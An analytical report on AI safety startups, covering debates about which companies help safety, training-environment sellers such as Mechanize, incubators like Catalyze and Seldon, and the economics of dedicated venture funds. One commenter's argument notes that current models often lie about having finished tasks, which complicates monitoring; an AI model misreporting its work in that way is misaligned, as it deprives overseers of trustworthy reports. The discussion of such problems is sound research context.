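In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Jacques Thibodeau (2025) asked LessWrong readers which companies are worth starting. He had been thinking about founding one for three years and complained of "constant whiplash". People told him that companies evaluating models were doing the labs' work for them, that work on jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards) missed the central problem, and that automating research was just capabilities work. Coordinal Research, his own project to automate safety research, had been moving towards becoming a nonprofit for the previous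 two months.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that almost all startups are good for the world, and that the exceptions are mostly companies that bet on building very powerful AI or speeding up AI research. But he thought people worried about AI were unusually likely to start such companies, because they took these technologies seriously before most investors did and so have an advantage in making money from them. A founder's understanding of the danger is therefore poor evidence that the company will reduce it.

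Another participant first wrote that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed this to companies building general-purpose frontier AI. The same person thought that the typical idea people believe does more good than harm actually does more harm. A third participant sorted companies by what they do, rating interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), evaluation and security as good, and Anthropic and the image generator Midjourney as debatable.

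The disagreement was partly about what "net positive" meant. Habryka counted Midjourney and the music generator Suno as good for the world because people value what they make. He agreed that how to build a company that substantially improves safety was a very different question. Midjourney can easily be net positive in his sense without making AI any safer. Nobody in the discussion tried to estimate how much any company had raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe.

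### The dispute over training environments

Training environments are the hardest case because the same product can teach a model to behave well or to become more capable. Mechanize, which sells them to leading labs, says that a model enters a simulation of a real job and has to complete a task, such as fixing a fault in an application. The environment grades the model's work, and the lab uses the grade as a reward in training, so the model gradually gets better at the job. This method is called reinforcement learning.

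Commenting on Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* in November 2025, Habryka predicted that encouraging young people to start AI safety organisations would, by default, produce companies selling "vaguely safety-adjacent" environments to big labs. He guessed that these companies would largely make things worse, and was more confident that they wouldn't make things much better.

Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations promoting safety. Habryka said the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within one to two years.

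Another commenter defended environments that train models to behave better. Current models often lie about whether they have finished a task, which makes it hard to notice a lie with a more sinister cause. If training removed most of the ordinary lies, labs could use more sensitive monitors without getting too many false alarms. Habryka accepted that some environments might help, but he expected most to be more like Wikipedia navigation exercises sold as a way to reduce false statements, which he considered simply an improvement in capabilities.

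Habryka was right that there was a lot of money to be made in this business, which has since grown very quickly. Shao (2026) reported in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that Halluminate sold finance environments to four top American labs and had annualised revenue in the mid tens of millions of dollars. Another seller, Fleet, went from $1 million in annualised revenue to more than $60 million within months, according to The Information.

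Neither of these companies appears to have come out of the AI safety field, though, so they don't show that safety-minded founders were the ones making it. Andon Labs is a less clear case. It took part in the first batch of Seldon Labs, an accelerator for AI security and assurance startups. Synaptic, an investor-data company, lists it among training-environment startups, but in the same list describes its product as benchmarks and evaluations for the safety and coherence of agents. These descriptions could both be accurate, because a lab can use the same test to measure a model or, by turning the score into a reward, to train it.

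The evidence doesn't yet settle who was right. The second year of Habryka's prediction runs until November 2027, and there seems to be no published count of founders who have moved from AI safety into this business. Kidd's figures cover what people in the field have founded, including many nonprofits, so the share of companies that sell environments, which is what an investor needs to know, must be higher than two in 150.

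Counting organisations also treats them all as equally important. If the two environment companies each did 100 times as much harm as the average safety organisation did good, they would outweigh all 150.

Mechanize shows that this concern is realistic. Its founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and told The Decoder that their goal was "to fully automate work". *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for the company's technology and some of its staff, which would be over $40 million per Mechanize employee. *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026) said that the deal was complete by September, and that co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had reportedly joined Google DeepMind.

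Google could have bought environments from other companies, so some of Mechanize's effect on AI progress would have happened anyway. But the price under discussion suggests Google didn't think it could easily find the same skills elsewhere. Mechanize is also a poor example of a safety startup going wrong, because it openly set out to automate work. Any investor who asked about its purpose could have rejected it. An environment company that says it is making models more honest would be much harder to judge.

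### What funds and incubators look for

Funds and incubators publish some of their criteria, and these could lead to quite different mistakes. Ralston's Safe AI Fund relies heavily on his broad test of a company's purpose, though TechCrunch reported that he would not back fully autonomous weapons. That rule is easy to apply but excludes very few companies that might speed up AI. According to the investor directory Superscout, the fund has more than 25 companies, and its themes include educational products for social and emotional resilience.

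A purpose test would include a sincere founder whose product has nothing to do with catastrophe. It could also exclude a founder who does an excellent job of protecting advanced models from theft but only wants to make money. Based on Habryka's argument, requiring sincerity may also fail to exclude the companies most likely to accelerate AI.

Juniper Ventures describes its interests by sector. Its mentoring stream at the training programme MATS covers "assurance infra", which includes audits, interpretability and insurance but also energy, computing power and data, according to MATS's *Juniper Ventures*. A company supplying cheap electricity to AI data centres would fit the list while helping labs train larger models. A seller of training environments might qualify under data or evaluations. An investor using the list could also overlook defences outside the AI industry, such as systems for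 detecting new diseases.

Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* is more specific, listing five ideas that Fifty Years would like to back through its programme for turning scientists into founders. Two of them, secure storage for models and a safe way to give outside researchers access, are clearly connected to catastrophic risk. A third, testing how models treat people in distress, addresses a real harm but probably does little to prevent a catastrophe.

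Its proposal for overseeing groups of AI agents is harder to judge. The company would monitor the agents, but it would also manage their costs and help make them "production-ready". It might give people more control over AI while also greatly increasing how much AI is used. An investor who approves the idea in advance can't know which effect would be larger, because that depends on what the founders build and who buys it.

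Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, has a programme for "defensive" technology. According to a Longterm Wiki entry, the programme will probably produce a wide variety of startups, only some of which may reduce existential risk. Whether a technology is defensive also depends on who uses it. Software that finds weaknesses in a company's network can help the company repair them or help an attacker get in.

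Seldon Labs comes closest to asking for the right result. It wants startups that "materially reduce catastrophic AI risk", and it acknowledges that some of its companies may drift towards less important problems. According to what appears to be a copy of its application page, *Build the Future of AI Safety*, reviewers consider both potential impact on safety and commercial viability. Requiring commercial viability would exclude a valuable product with only six possible customers. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a grantmaker could fund the product instead. The larger problem is that reviewers have to judge potential impact mostly from the founder's argument.

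Hobbhahn's conditions are stricter. A product must speed up safety more than capabilities, have a clear path to working on AGI, and get better at reducing extreme risks as the company improves it for customers. The last condition would exclude the refund software, whose customers would mostly ask for better handling of refunds. But his conditions could admit a company whose persuasive theory about future AI turns out to be wrong.

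These criteria assess what a company does much more than what would happen without it. When Seldon was raising money on Manifund, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked about the counterfactual impact of its first batch. Co-founder Esben Kran replied that Seldon had brought at least $565,000 of direct investment into the companies' funding rounds and helped them reincorporate as public benefit corporations. He also said it had blocked a predatory investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years.

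If Kran is right, Seldon made a real difference to these companies. But his answer is little evidence of how much the companies affected AI risk, which an investor also needs to know. Even if Seldon doubled a company's chance of survival, Seldon's effect on safety would be small if the company's product would have appeared a month later anyway. Kran is also a partner at Juniper, whose founder Nick Fitz advises Seldon, so approval from both organisations is weaker evidence than two independent judgments.

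## Why few founders start AI safety companies, and what incubators have achieved

People who could start an AI safety company usually have other good options, such as doing research at a nonprofit, working for an AI lab or building an ordinary startup with an easier market. Incubators try to persuade more of them to become founders and to help them do it well. The incubators' results are some of the best evidence on why so few people try.

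### Why people choose something else

One possible reason few people start AI safety companies is temperament. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, argues that the sceptical, cautious thinking that leads people to worry about AI catastrophe differs from the thinking that helps founders win over investors and release a first product.

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which ran from April 2020 to May 2021, tried to help people start organisations that would benefit humanity's long-term future. More than 250 current or possible founders answered its survey, but fewer than 25 had strong records in both entrepreneurship and the subject. People with both are therefore rare, but the survey doesn't show that having one makes the other less likely. If one person in a hundred had each and the two were unrelated, only one in ten thousand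 would have both.

Pay is a simpler reason. Suppose an engineer could earn $500,000 a year at a lab, or $120,000 running her own startup. Over four years she would give up $1.52 million. If the startup has a 10% chance of success, she breaks even on average only if her shares are worth $15.2 million when it succeeds. If she owns a fifth of the company by then, it has to sell for $76 million. Many founders hope for more than that, but it would be hard for a company with a dozen possible customers to reach that price.

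Even people who have already tried founding often choose a job. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project ended its fellowship by inviting teams to pitch for money, and three received offers. One accepted, another preferred work that would do more for its members' careers, and the third offer went to someone who found a job instead. The funders had more money available, so a lack of funding doesn't explain this. When discussing its second batch of startups, Seldon Labs named founders leaving to join labs as one way the programme could fail.

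People who expect powerful AI soon may also doubt that they have time to build a company. If the critical period ends in three years, a researcher who joins a lab today can contribute for all three, but a founder who needs two years to make a useful product can contribute for only one. The product would have to do three times as much good per year to be equally valuable. Some founders shorten their plans instead. Lyra Research, which took part in an incubator run by Catalyze Impact, thought AI could do most engineering and research work within six months, and asked for $100,000 to build as much as it could in that time. A grant suits that plan better than an investment from a fund that expects to wait ten years.

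Kidd thinks founders get too little status. He also says that researchers tend to have better pay and access to offices and advisers, and that career guides and podcasts mostly feature researchers. He blames grantmakers for holding back young organisations, sometimes deliberately, because they feared that rapid growth would lower the quality of the field.

### Kidd's growth figures

Kidd's main argument is that the AI safety field should become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, and that founders and training programmes are the main constraint because each can put many other people to work. Applications from researchers who want to mentor MATS trainees grow by 50% a year, while the number of working safety researchers grows by only 25%. The leading AI companies were growing two- to threefold a year.

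If the field grew by a factor of 1.25 each year, it would be about six times larger after eight years. Growing tenfold in that time would take a factor of 1.33 a year, which is only a little faster. Growing a hundredfold would take a factor of 1.78 a year, which is faster than even the growth in mentor applications, and would require a completely different kind of field.

These figures are better evidence of a need for more training programmes and research organisations than of a need for more companies. If many researchers want to mentor and few trainees find work, new employers would help. But the figures don't measure demand for safety products, and Kidd's examples of successful founders come mostly from nonprofits.

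Kidd admits that he is offering "a lot of hot takes" and has a conflict of interest, since he runs MATS, the kind of organisation he wants people to value more. MATS has grown from 15 trainees to 175 and plans to grow tenfold again, according to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He may still be right that founders deserve more status, but people who have built their careers on founding organisations are likely to think so.

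His essay also contains some evidence against a general shortage of founders. He lists six AI security startups that launched in 2025 with venture funding, so founders evidently come forward when there are customers and investors.

### Should founders understand more, or worry more?

Oliver Habryka replied that founders need a good understanding of the problem more than encouragement. Customers will not correct a founder who misunderstands catastrophic risk, so the founder has to notice the mistake alone. He wants future founders to write publicly about AI strategy first, or to spend a long time learning from someone who has.

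Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas on other people, and he encouraged them to publish their pitches. But he didn't think most founders needed to publish original research. He saw more value in helping people who can build organisations find problems worth working on.

Habryka also doubted that programmes can keep their standards as they grow, because people who want money and status learn to look like good applicants. Kidd pointed out that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that its trainees' technical skill had risen. Habryka replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process. He thought half of recent trainees could barely explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence, which Kidd denied.

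Both could be partly right, because they measure different things. Trainees can become better engineers while thinking less about strategy. An incubator that wants good companies has to find both qualities, and strategic thinking is much harder to test than programming.

Another reply to Kidd is that safety founders should be more cautious than ordinary founders. A venture investor can lose only the money invested, but a safety company can fail in ways that hurt other people. More Light, another organisation from Catalyze's programme, protects people who speak out against AI labs, and a careless mistake could expose a whistleblower. TamperSec, from the same programme, is building a secure box that detects physical tampering with AI hardware, partly so that governments can verify treaties. If the box didn't work, governments might trust a treaty that someone was breaking.

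The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project found that funders shared this concern. They preferred to give new founders a few months of funding with frequent reviews, particularly when a project could do harm. Short-term funding makes a bad project easier to stop, but it makes founding less attractive to someone with a secure job offer. In the comments on the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's retrospective, a critic argued that the organisers had exaggerated the danger and might discourage people from trying. Another commenter, who had previously warned about accidental harm, cared most about being able to close a harmful project. That may be harder with a company, because its investors will want it to continue while it might still make money.

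Caution can also lead founders to seek so much approval that they choose unoriginal ideas. The best opportunity may be a problem that nobody has noticed, and founders are unlikely to find it by asking funders what they want. Kidd is less worried about duplication. He thinks the field could use several more organisations that evaluate AI models, because the few that exist can't examine every danger in every new model.

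### Two early attempts

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project started with people and hoped they would find ideas. Ten fellows worked part-time for ten weeks, exploring ideas and meeting advisers. The fellowship cost about $80,000 and produced no AI safety company. Its one funded project was a study of practical measures such as cleaner air and preparation for nuclear war.

The organisers then started with ideas. They chose 15, found a respected adviser for each and contacted 50 possible founders. About a quarter of those people applied, but an adviser assessed candidates for only one idea. Some advisers lost interest, and many ideas turned out to need more research first. The project closed after spending about $300,000 in total. One of its three leaders had left for another job, the second was going to graduate school, and the third didn't want to run it alone.

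Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, also started with ideas when it tried to launch AI risk projects in 2023. Its team listed about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for four. It expected to launch one, which would prepare students for careers in American policy. Snodin, who led the team, estimated that five full-time staff could launch about two projects a year this way. He gave up on the approach partly because good founders were scarcer than he had expected. Funding was also harder to get, and his team couldn't offer founders much financial security, which may have put off the most experienced candidates.

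Both programmes concluded that AI safety is a poor fit for ordinary startup methods. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project knew of fewer than 20 startups in its area, and found almost no ideas suited to a founder who wanted to build a product and grow quickly. It warned against copying Y Combinator, which can choose from a far larger pool and worries much less about a startup harming the world. Critics answered that Y Combinator's pool was also small at first, and that an incubator exists to make the pool bigger.

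The critics' case looks better now than it did in 2021. Eric Ho, who had already built a recruiting company, co-founded the interpretability company Goodfire. It raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to a page of Catalyze's website preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. Goodfire is one exceptional company, but it shows that an experienced entrepreneur can find a safety idea that investors want.

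### What an incubator does

Surplus, which Manifund's founder Austin Chen announced in June 2026, is a typical recent programme. Applicants fill in a form and have a video interview. Founders then spend two weeks trying out ideas and possible co-founders, followed by ten weeks building their product in San Francisco (Austin, 2026). They get office space, weekly meetings with mentors and dinners with established founders. The programme ends with a Demo Day, planned for 16 October, when founders pitch to investors and philanthropic funders.

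Surplus invests $100,000 through a SAFE with a $2 million cap, which would give it 5% of the company just before the next funding round. Ralston's fund planned to pay the same amount for 1%. Surplus takes a bigger risk because it backs people who may not have an idea yet, but its money is expensive for a founder who could get Ralston's terms.

By July, Surplus had raised $1.5 million, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*. Of this, $1 million would go to ten investments. The incubator had interviewed 20 founders for about ten places and was still accepting applications more than two weeks after its original deadline. New programmes often extend their deadlines, so the extension is only weak evidence that good founders were hard to find.

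Catalyze puts more emphasis on finding a co-founder. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open*, participants test how well they work with people whose skills complement theirs, and can request a stipend meanwhile. Catalyze then introduces them to donors and investors. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network* describes one group of donors, who consider three to six nonprofit proposals per round. An organisation might need $50,000 to $300,000 from them to get started.

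Seldon is an accelerator, so it mostly helps existing teams. It invests at the start of the programme and advises founders on which problem to solve, how to sell the product and how to protect the company's mission. Fifty Years works with people at an earlier stage through 5050, its programme for scientists and engineers. Participants attend sessions for three or four hours a week, so they can find out whether they want to start a company without leaving their jobs or PhDs.

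| Programme | Size | What founders get | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project fellowship, 2020 | 10 fellows | A stipend and a chance to pitch for up to $100,000 | Either |
| Catalyze, winter 2024/25 | 11 organisations | A stipend on request and introductions to funders | 3 for-profits, 8 nonprofits or likely nonprofits |
| 5050 AI track, autumn 2025 | A cohort of researchers and engineers | Free training; Fifty Years takes no shares | For-profit |
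| Seldon, second batch, 2026 | 5 to 10 teams planned | An investment at the start | For-profit |
| Surplus, 2026 | About 10 founders planned | $100,000 for 5% | For-profit preferred |

Surplus will consider a grant for founders committed to a nonprofit structure, but says it will try to talk them out of that structure. One reader pointed out that about half of the organisations Surplus gives as examples are nonprofits or close to it. Surplus's interests also extend beyond AI safety and include fact-checking tools, educational games and job boards.

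### What the programmes report

Seldon has the strongest commercial results. Its first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon says the companies in the batch raised more than $10 million in total and won contracts with labs including xAI and Anthropic. It claims responsibility for $565,000 of direct investment, less than 6% of that total. Seldon's real contribution may be larger, since it says Workshop Labs credits it with the success of its funding round. But the companies would probably have raised much of the money without Seldon.

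The figures for 5050 are larger but cover every field. Fifty Years counts 340 participants and 78 companies, whose work includes DNA sequencing and self-sailing cargo boats. It reports that 95% succeed in raising a seed round, although this probably leaves out companies that never tried. In Britain, where the government agency ARIA pays for the programme, 86 people from two cohorts founded 26 companies and raised at least £7.75 million, according to ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years*. ARIA says the programme there included a specialised AI safety track, but doesn't report that track's companies separately.

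Less is public about the companies from Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme and BlueDot's Incubator Week. TamperSec received support from both def/acc and Catalyze, so both programmes can count it as a success. Seldon includes Lucid Computing in its first batch, while Kidd credits Halcyon Futures with helping to launch it. Adding up every incubator's results would therefore overstate how many safety companies they have produced.

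### Catalyze's eleven organisations

Catalyze's winter 2024/25 cohort is the easiest to follow because Catalyze published a description of all eleven organisations. The three for-profits were TamperSec; Netholabs, which records mouse brains to learn how to emulate a brain; and an unnamed company that Jacques Thibodeau was building to automate safety research. Four others were definitely nonprofits. The remaining four expected to be nonprofits or had started that way, and most of them were open to becoming companies.

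The programme had mixed success in helping participants find co-founders. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* set a target for at least 60% of participants to find a co-founder they still worked with four months later. Seven of the eleven organisations listed only one founder, and nine of the 16 listed founders (56%) had a co-founder. That is slightly below the target even if every team met through Catalyze, and any participants who left without an organisation would lower the figure further.

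Two organisations had named funders at launch. Luthien, which was turning research on controlling untrustworthy AI into usable software, had a seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. TamperSec had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and by November 2025 Kidd was listing it among venture-backed AI security startups.

Thibodeau originally chose a for-profit company because he thought it would grow faster, and he expected more than 99% of its employees to be AIs. Later in 2025 he said that Coordinal Research, his project with the same purpose, was moving towards nonprofit status. If Coordinal is the same organisation, only two of the cohort's three companies remained clearly for-profit.

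By March 2026, Catalyze said it had incubated about 15 organisations and that most had raised six or seven figures. If the total was exactly 15 and included all eleven from this cohort, at least eight had raised that much, and at most four of those were from outside the cohort. So at least four of the eleven had probably raised $100,000 or more. Catalyze had hoped that 30% of its organisations would each raise more than $1 million within a year, which would mean four from this cohort. The March figure doesn't show whether that happened, because it groups organisations that raised $100,000 with those that raised $5 million.

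There seems to be no public count of how many of the eleven were still operating in late 2026, or how many had changed their purpose. Catalyze has changed its approach and now mostly gives founders individual support.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a complete count wouldn't show how much difference an incubator made. Suppose seven of eleven organisations raised money. Incubators choose promising founders, so perhaps five would have raised money without help, and the incubator would deserve credit for two. Even those two might be luck, because if each organisation had a five-in-eleven chance on its own, seven or more would raise money about 18% of the time.

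An incubator could estimate its effect by comparing the founders it admits with the applicants it narrowly rejects, tracking how many in each group start organisations, raise money and are still working on the same problem two years later. Choosing randomly among applicants it considers equally good would be a stronger test. *Build the Future of AI Safety* describes Seldon's first batch as invitation-only, so Seldon couldn't have used either method for that batch.

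Founders' opinions are a poor guide to whether an incubator changed what they did. In 2020 Jade Leung, who helped run the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, advised three existing organisations. They rated her help as very useful, but she stopped because she thought she had mostly brought forward discussions they would have had without her. A founder of the sailing boat company says there was only about a 10% chance that they would have started it without 5050. That estimate is closer to what an incubator needs to know, but Fifty Years chose which founders to quote.

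The amount an organisation raises also partly reflects its incubator's contacts. If Catalyze introduces a founder to its own donors and they give $100,000, the organisation counts as a success by this measure before it has done any work. Survival is also a flawed measure, since a founder who closes a useless project after six months may have made a better decision than one who keeps it going for five years.

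Habryka offered Kidd a bet on how well the organisations Kidd admired would turn out. After five years, a small panel of people they both trusted would decide the result. The panel would have to rely on judgment, but it could consider whether an organisation had made AI safer, which is more important than what the incubators' published counts measure.

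## The finances and record of venture funds for AI safety

A venture fund can back several useful safety companies and still fail, because its investors judge it by the money it returns. Even a small fund needs some very large exits, and so far few AI safety startups look likely to provide one.

### What a $25 million fund has to earn

Suppose a fund raises $25 million to invest in AI safety startups. Its managers charge 2% a year for ten years, which comes to $5 million and leaves $20 million for investments. Many managers charge less in later years, so this slightly overstates the fees. Limited partners can't easily get their money out for a decade and could lose most of it, so early-stage funds commonly aim to return about three times what they raised, which for this fund is $75 million.

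Suppose the fund invests $1 million in each of 20 companies and gets 10% of each. Each company then raises three more rounds, selling a fifth of itself to new investors every time. That cuts the fund's share to 10% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 5%, by the time of exit, so the fund needs exits worth $1.5 billion in total.

The real target is a bit higher because managers usually keep 20% of the profit. For the limited partners to receive $75 million after that, the fund has to bring in $87.5 million, which requires exits of $1.75 billion.

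Even $1.5 billion is an average of $75 million per company, and most of the companies will probably fail. If 12 return nothing and six sell for $50 million each, the other two have to sell for $600 million each.

One success could bring in most of the target. Investors have valued Goodfire, the interpretability company, at $1.25 billion. A 5% share would be worth $62.5 million on paper, five-sixths of the target. With 5% shares in smaller companies, the fund would need 25 exits of $50 million each to make the same amount, which is more companies than it owns.

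A shortage of suitable companies therefore hurts a dedicated fund badly. Suppose one safety startup in 20 eventually sells for $1 billion or more. A fund that owns shares in 20 startups has a 64% chance of including at least one of these, but a fund that can find only eight worth backing has a 34% chance. If the founders were willing to sell enough shares, the smaller group could still take $20 million, or $2.5 million each. The average return would be the same as from spreading that money across 20 startups, but the fund would be much more likely to lose money.

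In its narrow count, New Market Pitch found nine disclosed funding rounds for AI safety companies in the first five months of 2026. At that rate, there would be about 65 in three years, and a fund making 20 investments over that period would have to join almost a third of them. Many companies never disclose their early rounds, so the true share is lower.

The funds' portfolios overlap, though. According to Superscout, Juniper Ventures has backed Goodfire, the insurance company AIUC, Apollo Research and Gray Swan, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. Ralston's Safe AI Fund also invested in AIUC, and Lionheart Ventures, an adjacent fund, also invested in Gray Swan. Three companies from Seldon's first batch are in Juniper's portfolio. The overlap is only weak evidence of a shortage of startups to fund, since early investors often share rounds and Juniper has close ties to Seldon.

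The easiest remedy for a manager is to invest in ordinary AI companies too. Adding 12 of them to the eight safety companies would bring the chance of a billion-dollar exit back to 64%, if they succeed as often as safety companies do. Limited partners who mainly want a return might welcome this, but only 40% of the money would go to safety if every company got the same amount.

A $25 million fund has $500,000 a year for salaries, lawyers, accountants and travel, so its managers have a good reason to want a bigger fund. But a bigger fund also needs bigger exits. With the same 5% shares, a $100 million fund needs exits totaling $6 billion.

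### The Safe AI Fund's smaller cheques

Ralston's fund makes much smaller investments. Each $100,000 SAFE has a $10 million cap, so it buys about 1% of a company. Three more rounds like those above would dilute that stake to about 0.5%. If the company then sold for $1 billion, the fund would receive about $5 million, or 50 times its investment.

The cap is only the maximum valuation at which the SAFE converts. If the next investors value the company at $5 million, the SAFE converts at that lower valuation and Ralston gets about 2% of the company.

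Small cheques don't reduce the need for large exits. Ralston's fund has more than 25 companies, so at $100,000 each it would have invested about $2.5 million. To return three times that, it would need exits of about $1.5 billion, the same as the $25 million fund, because it owns a much smaller part of each company. Small cheques do let a fund back more companies with the same money.

Running such a fund also takes a lot of time relative to the possible reward. According to the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, Ralston offers weekly office hours, introductions to investors and help closing a seed round. An hour a week with each of 25 companies would fill most of a working week, in return for half a percent of each. Ralston may well have other reasons to do this, but it would be hard to hire someone else for it. Maginative describes the fund as a stepping stone to Y Combinator or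 a seed round, since it isn't set up to support companies all the way to an exit.

### The two dedicated funds

Ten investors come up regularly as possible funders of AI safety startups. Only two, Juniper Ventures and the Safe AI Fund, are clearly dedicated to AI safety, and both define the field broadly.

Juniper launched its first fund in 2024, and its second is a real example of the $25 million fund above. Juniper Ventures (2025) reported to the SEC, the American financial regulator, that it was seeking $25 million and had raised $5.3 million from ten investors. The first sale was on 24 October 2025 and the filing is dated 19 November, so Juniper raised about a fifth of its target in under four weeks, which isn't obviously slow.

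DNV, a company that sets technical standards and certifies products, committed $2.5 million to the second fund, a tenth of its target, after working with Juniper for about six months. DNV has a commercial interest in the field because it wants to provide assurance for AI. The fund's first three investments were in Apollo Research; Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for sensitive data. Only Apollo's work, as DNV describes it, is directly about dangerous behaviour by AI models.

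In March 2026 Juniper also raised $10.3 million from four investors to buy shares in one company, Axiom, according to Newest Business' *Juniper Co-Invest*. That is nearly twice what the second fund had reported four months earlier. Investors may find it easier to invest in a company they can examine than in 20 companies that Juniper hasn't chosen yet. Juniper was still active in November 2026, when its partners were offering to mentor new founders through MATS.

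The Safe AI Fund started in 2025. Ralston announced it in *Accelerating Safely*, which asked for companies that improve information security, make models easier to align or understand, or give early warning of new diseases. Because the fund's scope was wide from the start, its range of investments doesn't show that Ralston ran out of safety companies.

*Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders dated 19 March 2026, lists Juniper and the Safe AI Fund as taking applications. It names LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the entrepreneur Eric Ries and Ralston among Juniper's backers, so both dedicated funds depend partly on Ralston.

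### The adjacent funds

Among the others, Halcyon Ventures is the closest to a dedicated fund. It belongs to Halcyon Futures, which founder Mike McCormick describes on Founder Lodge as both a nonprofit and a venture firm. McCormick was previously a partner at a large venture firm, and The Delphi Podcast sums up his approach as "nonprofit first, fund second". He says Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organisations in two years, and that those organisations later raised over $300 million. As with the incubators, it's hard to know how much they would have raised without its help.

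Granted AI, a grants database, lists at least 13 companies in the portfolio of Halcyon's venture fund. The fund's size does not appear to be public. In late 2026, Halcyon was looking for founders in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to MATS.

Lionheart Ventures invests in AI and mental health. F4 Fund's *Lionheart Ventures* lists shares in Anthropic and Gray Swan, but also in the meditation app Calm, an astrology app, a scooter company and several developers of psychedelic treatments. F4 Fund says Lionheart narrowed its interests to AI and mental health over time, rather than giving up on AI safety. It invested in Gray Swan in 2026.

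Lionheart had raised $10 million for its second fund by May 2026, according to Venture Capital Journal's *Lionheart Ventures raises $10m for Fund II, target size unknown*. After fees, that would pay for about five investments of its preferred size, around $1.5 million. Fees of 2% would bring in $200,000 a year, which Lionheart's five partners would struggle to live on without fees from the first fund or other income. The firm may raise more.

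Mythos Ventures is the least clearly an AI safety fund of the ten. It launched in September 2023 with $14 million. In its announcement, it promised to consider AI risk when choosing companies, but said it would invest across the AI industry in businesses that more advanced AI wouldn't make obsolete. Its first investments included Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, a company building stone-carving robots, and a company that values property for tax. In an interview with BNN Bloomberg (2023), founder Vishal Maini said safe and ethical development would remain his priority.

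Mythos later invested in at least one clear AI safety company. PipeSeed's *Mythos Ventures* lists a $7 million seed round from August 2024 for a maker of interpretability tools, apparently Goodfire. But by 2026 Mythos's portfolio also included space weather, nuclear fusion and surgical robots, according to Altss' *Mythos Ventures*. Mythos says it writes cheques of up to $2 million, so a $14 million fund could have spent most of its money in three years. There is no public sign of a second fund.

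Metaplanet and Macroscopic Ventures differ from ordinary venture funds. Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, has existed since 2011. It is "evergreen", meaning it can hold shares indefinitely and reinvest its earnings, without having to return everything to limited partners after ten years. Altss' *Metaplanet Holdings* puts its portfolio at more than 170 companies, in fields including energy, space and biology. Altss found no sign of Metaplanet investing in other people's funds, but Mythos names it as a backer.

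Tech.eu's *Metaplanet* lists 19 European investments by Metaplanet in 2021 and 2022, 14 in the next three years and none in 2026. The decline may not mean that Metaplanet is retreating from Europe, because the list is incomplete and omits its November 2026 investment in the London company Sequent. Only four of the 33 listed deals are in the AI category, so they provide little evidence about Metaplanet's support for AI safety.

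Macroscopic, the Swiss nonprofit that also invests, started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. Because it has since changed its name again, someone looking for Polaris in 2026 could wrongly conclude that it had closed. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025 and had invested in Anthropic's first two large rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. It can spend up to $100 million a year on grants and investments, including some for animal welfare, according to its recruitment page on Impactpool, *Macroscopic Ventures*.

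The Anthology Fund has the largest published size of the ordinary venture funds but the weakest connection to safety. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm, provides the fund's $100 million and runs it with Anthropic. At the launch in 2024, Anthropic said the fund would support startups using Anthropic's technology in areas such as healthcare, law and education. The fund also invests in tools for trust and safety, but a company could qualify just by building a popular product on Anthropic's models. If it counts as a safety fund, so should Mozilla Ventures, which invests in "trustworthy AI" and took five of its companies to a summit in India, according to its *At the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

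Less is known about the last two funds. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, started Babuschkin Ventures in 2025 to back AI safety research and startups building AI agents. These two aims could conflict, since better agents make AI more capable. Auspicious Fund invests in companies "shaping the future of AI and humanity", a description that could cover almost any AI startup. *Funding* lists both as taking applications in March 2026.

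| Investor | Started | Published size | Recent sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper Ventures | 2024 | Second fund: $5.3m of a $25m target by November 2025 | Mentoring founders, November 2026 |
| Safe AI Fund | 2025 | Undisclosed | Taking applications, March 2026 |
| Halcyon Ventures | 2022 or 2023 | No public figure | Looking for founders, late 2026 |
| Lionheart Ventures | By 2021 | Second fund: $10m by May 2026 | Listed as active, September 2026 |
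| Mythos Ventures | 2023 | $14m | Not taking applications, March 2026 |
| Metaplanet | 2011 | No public figure | Invested in Sequent, November 2026 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 2019 | About $200m in assets in 2022 | Taking applications, March 2026 |
| Anthology Fund | 2024 | $100m | Taking applications, March 2026 |
| Babuschkin Ventures | 2025 | Unclear | Taking applications, March 2026 |
| Auspicious Fund | Unclear | Unclear | Taking applications, March 2026 |

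### Have related funds closed?

None of the filings, announcements and listings for these ten investors records a closure. People sometimes say that venture funds connected to AI safety have been closing, and that could still be true, because a fund can stop making new investments without telling anyone.

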